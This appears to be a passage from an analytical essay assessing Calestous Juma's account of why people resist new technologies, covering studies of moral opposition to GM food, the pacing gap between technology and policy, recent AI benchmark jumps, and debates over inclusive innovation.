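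Gray and Schein (2016) argue in *No Absolutism Here* that people can agree with an absolute statement without being absolutists. They give the example of child prostitution, which nearly everyone would ban whatever its benefits, because it harms children. When they reanalysed the 2013 survey, perceived risk predicted support for restrictions far better than disgust did, even among absolutists. They put the ratio at more than 30 to 1. This exaggerates the difference, because disgust and perceived risk tend to go together and the calculation credits nearly all of the overlap to risk. The reanalysis also cannot show which came first, since people may judge a food dangerous because it disgusts them.

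Their example also supports the opposing view. People who would ban child prostitution because of the harm it does would still refuse to allow it for any amount of money, so a conviction can begin as a belief about harm and become something its holder will not trade.

*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* describes five studies that challenge the survey question. Most apparent absolutists misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. After the researchers clarified it and screened out those who could not, absolutism fell to nearly zero. Most opponents were willing to welcome GM food once the researchers helped them imagine a world in which it was safe and useful. This suggests that fear of harm explains opposition better than moral conviction does. But the screening may have removed some of the firmest opponents, because a person who cannot imagine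 safe GM food is unlikely to believe a study that finds it safe.

A German survey gives another reason to be careful with the question. Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023), in *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, put three absolute statements to each of 636 people. Opponents agreed with 2.29 of them on average. Supporters, who saw a version in favour of the technology, agreed with 1.42. One of the supporters' statements was that governments should allow GM crops however great the risks and however small the benefits. Few people seem likely to believe that literally, so some respondents on both sides were probably just showing how strongly they felt.

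Jauernig and colleagues found signs of a moral difference between opponents and supporters. Among opponents, 67 per cent thought it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, compared with 79 per cent of supporters. The two sides did equally well on three reasoning puzzles, so opponents do not seem less reflective.

When researchers keep the original wording, absolutism remains common. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) report on nationally representative samples totalling 1,599 people. Among opponents, 81 per cent in the United States, 87 per cent in Germany and 93 per cent in France said the consequences would not change their view. These people were also more willing than other opponents to take part in activism. The figures match those in the researchers' 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States,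 Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, so the answers probably date from that year or earlier. In the talk, they reported that between 9 and 31 per cent of absolutists changed their minds, depending on the argument, and concluded that the opposition responds specifically to moral counter-arguments. If so, moral convictions can shift, though not for the reasons that Juma or the knowledge-deficit view would suggest.

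Another finding is more troublesome for Juma. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, found that absolutist opposition went with a tendency to feel creeped out, rather than disgusted, by strange and slightly abnormal events. Rejecting a food because it seems strange comes close to rejecting it because it is new, which Juma says people seldom do.

Disputes over artificial intelligence (AI) also include people with no obvious loss to fear. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI. Individuals usually acted after a system had harmed them personally. Unions, professional bodies and groups of employees often objected without any immediate harm, as in the 2021 boycott over Project Nimbus, Google's cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Moral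 conviction explains that boycott better than lost income does. But a union may be protecting its members' future wages. Pi and colleagues also chose varied, well-documented cases, so their study cannot show how common each motive is.

### What would count against Juma

Because Juma counts a threatened worldview as a loss, he could fit nearly all of these results into his thesis. He could even say that people who find genetic engineering creepy fear losing what is familiar. But if loss is defined broadly enough to fit every opponent, the thesis no longer explains why any of them object.

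To test the idea, researchers would have to list the losses in advance and measure them separately from the opposition. They would have to leave worldview off the list, or count it only when people expected a specific change, such as their children giving up a religious practice. Before a technology arrived, researchers could ask people how they expected it to affect their income, their standing and their say in decisions, how strange it seemed, and whether they thought it was morally wrong. If strangeness and moral disapproval predicted later opposition and the expected losses did not, Juma would be mistaken. It would also count against him if developers guaranteed people's incomes and gave them a real say, and the opposition stayed just as strong.

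Juma's comparison between phones and crops needs a similar test, because the social psychologist Martin Bauer offers another explanation. Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects*, points out that buying a computer is different from buying a nuclear power plant. When each person can decide how much of a technology to use, opposition scatters and may never become a movement. Nuclear power mostly requires a yes or no from a whole country. People who disliked mobile phones could decline to buy one, but they could not decline to live near a field of transgenic maize. Phones may have escaped serious opposition because individuals could refuse them, not because they threatened no incumbent. Fluoride in tap water helps separate the two explanations, because it threatens no obvious incumbent but leaves individuals little choice, and it has met decades of opposition.

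### Motives and the word "resistance"

Even a correct account of people's motives does not settle whether their objections are sound. Juma told Spooner that the fossil fuel industry resists renewable energy. A coal company benefits from pointing out that solar panels produce nothing at night, which is true. Don Young's wish to break a salmon company has no bearing on whether escaped engineered fish would harm wild ones. A company that declares its own fish safe also has money at stake. Such interests are a good reason to check what someone says.

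Juma partly accepts this. *Why important innovations stall* acknowledges that new products raise legitimate health and environmental concerns, and recommends caution where the science is uncertain. But it also quotes him on "unreasonable obstruction to change", and gives no rule for distinguishing such obstruction from legitimate concern.

Juma told Spooner that opponents have often vandalised research facilities to stop researchers collecting data that might help a product win approval. People who only doubt that a crop is safe should usually want the trial to go ahead, so wrecking it suggests that they have another objection, which could be moral or financial. But a neighbour who fears that pollen will escape from the trial has a safety reason to stop it.

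The word "resistance" can also prejudice the question. Bauer reports the complaint that it serves mainly to blame those who resist, because it assumes a manager's view that the new technology is the normal course of events and its opponents are a defect. Juma's title goes further by calling them enemies. Rival explanations can have the same bias. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?* notes that promoters of genetic engineering have often attributed opposition to ignorance or strict moral views, both of which place the problem in the opponents rather than the product.

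Bauer still kept the word "resistance", partly because it also has honourable meanings. In Germany it recalls the struggle against totalitarianism, and since the 1970s Germans arguing about technology have spoken of an "acceptance crisis" instead. He compared resistance to acute pain, which warns people that something is going wrong and makes them change what they are doing. Both pain and public opposition can be false alarms, but an innovator who took the comparison seriously would find out what opponents had noticed before trying to win them over.

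## The pace of change and the case for sharing the gains

Juma thought resistance was becoming a bigger problem because technology now changes faster than the societies that have to absorb it. He told Overly that technologies "advance in an exponential way", while governments think about innovation "in a slow and linear way", so new products constantly surprise them. He gave the example of the ride-hailing company Uber, which had spread to cities around the world and drawn protests from taxi commissions before most governments had worked out a response. The pacing gap is the difference between how fast technology changes and how fast laws, institutions and skills adjust. According to *Why important innovations stall*, Juma believed it was widening.

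Straight-line thinking goes wrong when a technology improves exponentially. Suppose its performance doubles every year, from 1 at the start to 2 after one year. An official who expects it to keep rising by 1 a year will predict 3 for the second year, slightly below the true figure of 4. For the tenth year the official will predict 11, when the true figure is 1,024. A government can therefore seem to be keeping up for several years before it turns out to be badly wrong.

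Exponential change can be slow. Juma told Spooner that solar power cost about $20 per kilowatt hour when he studied it in the 1980s and about 25 cents by 2016, though these figures look more like the price of a panel per watt. The price fell 80-fold over some thirty years, halving roughly every five years, which gave governments plenty of time to notice. Whether a society can adapt in time depends on how the doubling or halving time compares with the time it takes to pass a law or retrain a worker.

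### Machines that learn faster than workers

Juma made that comparison for artificial intelligence in 2016. He told Spooner that machines could already learn certain tasks faster than society could retrain the workers they affected, and called this largely unprecedented. In his article *Innovation and Its Discontents*, he was more cautious about the timing, writing that robots would soon learn faster than people could train. He was also blunter about the result, calling it irrational to think that no workers would "go the way of the draft animal". He gave no figures for either version.

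The speed of change affects who bears the loss. If a trade takes fifty years to disappear, most of its members can finish their careers while their children learn something else. If it takes five, workers' skills lose their value in mid-career, and Mokyr thought such people had the most reason to resist. Retraining helps them only if the new job still exists when they finish the course.

Juma also feared that rapid change would affect people whose jobs were safe. He told Spooner that it was producing "technological anxiety", which could slow the adoption of new technologies and leave people disenchanted with innovation in general. He noted that Bill Gates and the Cambridge scientist Martin Rees were urging caution about AI. Juma thought society should find a new *modus vivendi*, or way of living, with AI rather than oppose it. He didn't say what its terms would be, though he mentioned to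 Overly that Google and others were working on a "kill button" for AI products. Such a button might stop a dangerous machine, but it wouldn't help workers who lost their jobs to AI that worked as intended.

### Progress in the laboratory and change in society

Recent AI progress supports Juma's complaint that governments plan for steady change when change is not steady. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning with small computer games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent on these games, which people could always solve. On 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Most of the rise came in the eight weeks between OpenAI's entry of 9 July, which scored 7.78 per cent, and its entry of 2 September,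 which scored 99.95 per cent.

The test set-up makes a large difference to these scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model came close to 100 per cent when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, but scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only its own written notes. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also came with the set-up that preserved hidden reasoning. Even 62.7 per cent is far above what an official would have predicted by extending the March results in a straight line. The scores show a sudden jump, which is even harder to plan for than exponential growth. They cannot show exponential growth because a score capped at 100 cannot keep doubling.

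A jump in test scores does not put anybody out of work until somebody uses the system to do a job. ARC Prize itself warns that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton argues more generally for judging technologies by how people use them rather than by when they were invented. Raven (2026), in *shock therapy for the hype hustle*, quotes his view that "the characteristic feature of our age has not been innovation but imitation". Edgerton also thinks predictions of revolutionary change have a long and mostly poor record, which people making new ones have to ignore to sound convincing. That should make readers careful with Juma's word "unprecedented".

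Juma's examples fit Edgerton's approach quite well. Kenyan banks had no reason to worry about mobile phones until entrepreneurs began using them to transfer money. Uber mostly combined existing things, such as smartphones, maps and private cars, yet it caught governments unprepared. A pacing gap can therefore open when a technology spreads quickly, even without much technical progress, and rapid progress need not open one if few people use the result. The delay between a technical advance and its wide use may be shorter for AI than for most technologies. American farmers had to buy tractors one at a time, whereas a software company can give millions of existing customers a better model overnight.

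### Has resistance changed in 600 years?

Juma told Spooner that the dynamics of resistance had "hardly changed" in the 600 years his book covers. Human nature was the same, he said, and technical progress only added to the uncertainty that sets off public controversies. Winton Bates, who reviewed the book on his blog, was surprised that Juma wrote so little about changing attitudes, such as the growing enthusiasm for useful knowledge in western Europe from about 300 years ago, which Mokyr has described. Juma replied that the number of technologies available had changed, but public responses had stayed much the same because "we have not found a way to reprogram the amygdala", a part of the brain involved in fear.

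This reconciles his two claims, because people react to a threatened loss as they always have, but threats now arrive more often and leave less time to adjust. He also told Spooner that inequality had become more acceptable and that some businesses now "glorify social disruption", which would strengthen this reaction. But we cannot tell from nine disputes, all chosen because people fought over them, whether general hostility has risen or fallen.

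Stefanski (2026), in *Cultural Capital and the Productivity of Ideas*, tried to measure that level. He had language models read 23,064 books from the Western tradition, in English or in translation, and judge whether passages endorsed or rejected certain values. Two of the values, deference to authority and discomfort with uncertainty, should make a society less open to new ideas. The other two, individualism and long-term planning, should make it more open. Each value gets a score from 0 to 100, and older books count for gradually less as new ones appear. Stefanski's index of resistance divides the sum of the first pair by the sum of the second:

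- in the year 1000, (77.4 + 84.5) ÷ (36.8 + 42.2) = 2.05
- in 1920, (55.2 + 64.4) ÷ (50.5 + 67.5) = 1.01

By this measure, resistance fell by 51 per cent.

The models scored what a book expresses approval of, which a word count can get badly wrong. Venture Smith's 1798 account of his own enslavement is full of words about command, so a word count gave it the highest possible score for approving of hierarchy, while the models gave it zero. Fourteen literary scholars compared pairs of books without seeing the scores, and their choices matched the models' scores in 93 per cent of the cases where they knew both books and picked one. This was a fairly easy test because Stefanski had chosen pairs with strong contrasts. A separate set of about 5,000 books also showed a decline, of 36 per cent between 1500 and 1890.

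The evidence for the early centuries is much weaker. The index fell fastest between 1130 and 1230, but the collection averages fewer than three books per decade from 1000 to 1499. The books also reflect the values of a literate Western minority, and the series stops in 1920.

The study weakens Juma's explanation more than his observation. If values can shift this far while the human brain stays the same, biology does not determine how a society receives new ideas. But Stefanski measured general values, not reactions to particular technologies, and a culture can admire innovators while an industry fights one of them. The American dairy lobby won its laws against margarine when the index was near its lowest point.

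Stefanski has also collected older cases, some of which fit Juma's thesis. In *When "Innovator" Was an Insult Rather Than a Compliment* (2026), he retells the Roman historian Suetonius's story of an engineer who offered the emperor Vespasian a cheap way to haul columns. Vespasian paid him but declined the device, saying that he had to feed his poor. He was worried about lost work some 1,900 years before Juma wrote. A proclamation of 1548 fits the thesis less well. It threatened prison for anyone in England who "doeth innovate" in church ceremonies. Juma could say that the government was protecting its power over religion, but the offence named in the proclamation was innovation itself.

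### What inclusive innovation would involve

Juma's remedy is inclusive innovation, in which people who may lose from a technology share in its benefits, its risks and the decisions about it. *Why important innovations stall* lists the measures he had in mind but gives no examples. A hypothetical example is a foreign company that wants to sell pest-resistant maize in a country where farmers buy pesticide from local dealers.

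Public colleges would train local people in plant genetics so that the country could develop its own seed. The company might form a joint venture with a local seed firm or even with the pesticide dealers, giving them a stake in the crop that threatens their trade. It would manage its patents fairly, perhaps by licensing them cheaply to public breeders. Juma also proposed dividing up markets so that the new technology is used for products that do not compete with existing ones, so the company might start with a crop that no local farmer sells. The government would keep its policies steady enough for long partnerships between the company and local institutes.

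Farmers and the wider public would help decide whether and how to use the maize. Juma argued that people accept risks more readily "if they have been part of the process of deciding on their use". He told Overly that companies should also involve the people affected in designing a product. National leaders would get scientific advice from academies and from advisers in their own offices, and would act on it quickly.

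Two of Juma's proposals for regulators address the pacing gap directly. He wanted them to compare a new product's risks with those of the product it would replace, which for the maize means spraying. He also preferred flexible standards, which regulators can revise as evidence comes in, to rigid laws (p. 252). The rest of his programme is slow. A college needs years to train a plant geneticist, and Juma himself argued that governments no longer have that much time.

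Training and joint ventures deal with lost income, and public participation deals with lost power. These measures offer much less to people who think the technology is wrong. They might value a hearing, but they would not want a share in the seed company.

### The objections

Adam Thierer, who otherwise admired the book, thought Juma wrote about inclusion in generalities and never showed how to put it into practice without giving vested interests a veto over technologies they disliked. He also doubted that public education, which Juma wanted to improve, could keep up with exponential change. If technology moves that fast, new panics may always start before teachers have dealt with the old ones.

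The charge of vagueness is partly unfair, since joint ventures and patent licences are specific enough. But Juma's list leaves out who counts as affected, who pays, and what happens if those affected refuse. Thierer's worry about education is less convincing. The American students in the genetics experiment changed their attitudes after three weeks of short online lessons, so explaining a technology need not take long, although retraining someone for a different occupation does.

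His fear of a veto is the most serious of his objections, as the margarine dispute shows. Dairy farmers were among those likely to lose, so an inclusive process would have had to include them. They would have welcomed a rule that kept margarine to uses that did not compete with butter. The laws that made margarine pink had much the same purpose. A reserved market can ease a change or block it, depending on how long it lasts and who decides when it ends. Juma's list doesn't specify either.

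Bates objected that some people lose from innovations that benefit nearly everyone else, and that inclusion cannot change that. He also expected interest groups to lobby for special treatment once political leaders set out to manage the balance between change and continuity. The consumer, environmental, industry and union groups that governments invite to speak for citizens would look after their own members. Bates thought elected politicians represented the broader public better, and he wanted independent public inquiries to examine each group's claims, perhaps on the model of Australia's Productivity Commission. He thought the public would keep accepting disruption as long as it expected innovation to continue raising living standards widely.

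An independent inquiry could well expose a weak argument against a new product, but it would not help a dairy farmer who faces ruin, for whom cheaper groceries are poor compensation. People facing such losses will keep lobbying whether or not a government invites them to take part. Bates's proposal protects the public from their demands but does not reduce their losses.

### Juma's reply

In a reply that Bates added to his review, Juma insisted that inclusive innovation was compatible with creative destruction, because the disruption often comes largely from the business model rather than the technology. He gave two examples of partnerships between governments and companies that had spread the gains while new technologies displaced old ones.

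People had worried that mobile phones in Africa would be a toy for the rich, but cheap handsets and prepaid airtime brought them within reach of the poor. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, companies such as DuPont, which stood to lose their markets, joined the research into substitutes. An amendment to the treaty promoted sharing the new technologies with developing countries.

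The phone example answers a different objection from the one Bates made. Low prices gave poor customers a share of the benefits, which should weaken the belief that only a few will gain. But customers were not the people who stood to lose. Juma had told Thought Economics that phones met little resistance because they had not competed with incumbent practices, but he told Bates that they had displaced an incumbent technology. At least one group of incumbents, the banks, had something to protect. Juma writes in his World Economic Forum article that Kenyan firms called their service money "transfer" because banks would not let telephone companies hold money. He does not say that anyone offered the banks a share.

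The Montreal Protocol is a much better answer, because DuPont really was a likely loser and the change went ahead anyway. It also partly addresses Thierer's fear of a veto. The companies helped to find substitutes while the treaty phased out their old products, so taking part did not let them keep the old market. But a chemical company can switch its laboratories and factories to a new chemical, much as Lancashire mill owners could buy steam engines. A worker whose only asset is a skill can't switch in this way, and neither of Juma's examples includes such a worker.

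Juma admitted that his remedy has limits. American supporters of farm horses tried to keep them in use alongside tractors. *Innovation and Its Discontents* reports that the Horse Association of America issued leaflets calling the mule "the only fool-proof tractor ever built" and pointing out that horses could reproduce while tractors only lost value. Juma told Bates that the proposal for coexistence failed because it came too late and tractors were so superior. He concluded that in many areas of technological change inclusive innovation "is not a viable option". He added that butter and margarine had coexisted for a long time, but not as the result of an inclusive strategy.

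Juma's two reasons for the horse's defeat have different implications for whether an earlier proposal could have saved it. If the proposal failed because it came too late, an earlier one might have worked. He writes in his World Economic Forum article that early tractors offered little advantage over horses. That was the time to negotiate, but few people would have seen the need because nobody could be sure that the tractor would win. If the tractor's superiority was decisive, an earlier proposal would not have saved the horses, though it might have given breeders and farmhands longer to find other work.

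The concession has wider implications than Juma acknowledged, because he had compared workers displaced by robots to draft animals. Public training, the first measure on his list, is the one that fails if machines learn new jobs faster than people can. Unlike horses, displaced workers can vote, own shares and receive an income from the machines that replace them. Juma wanted them to have "ample opportunity to benefit" from new technologies, but his list does not include paying them.
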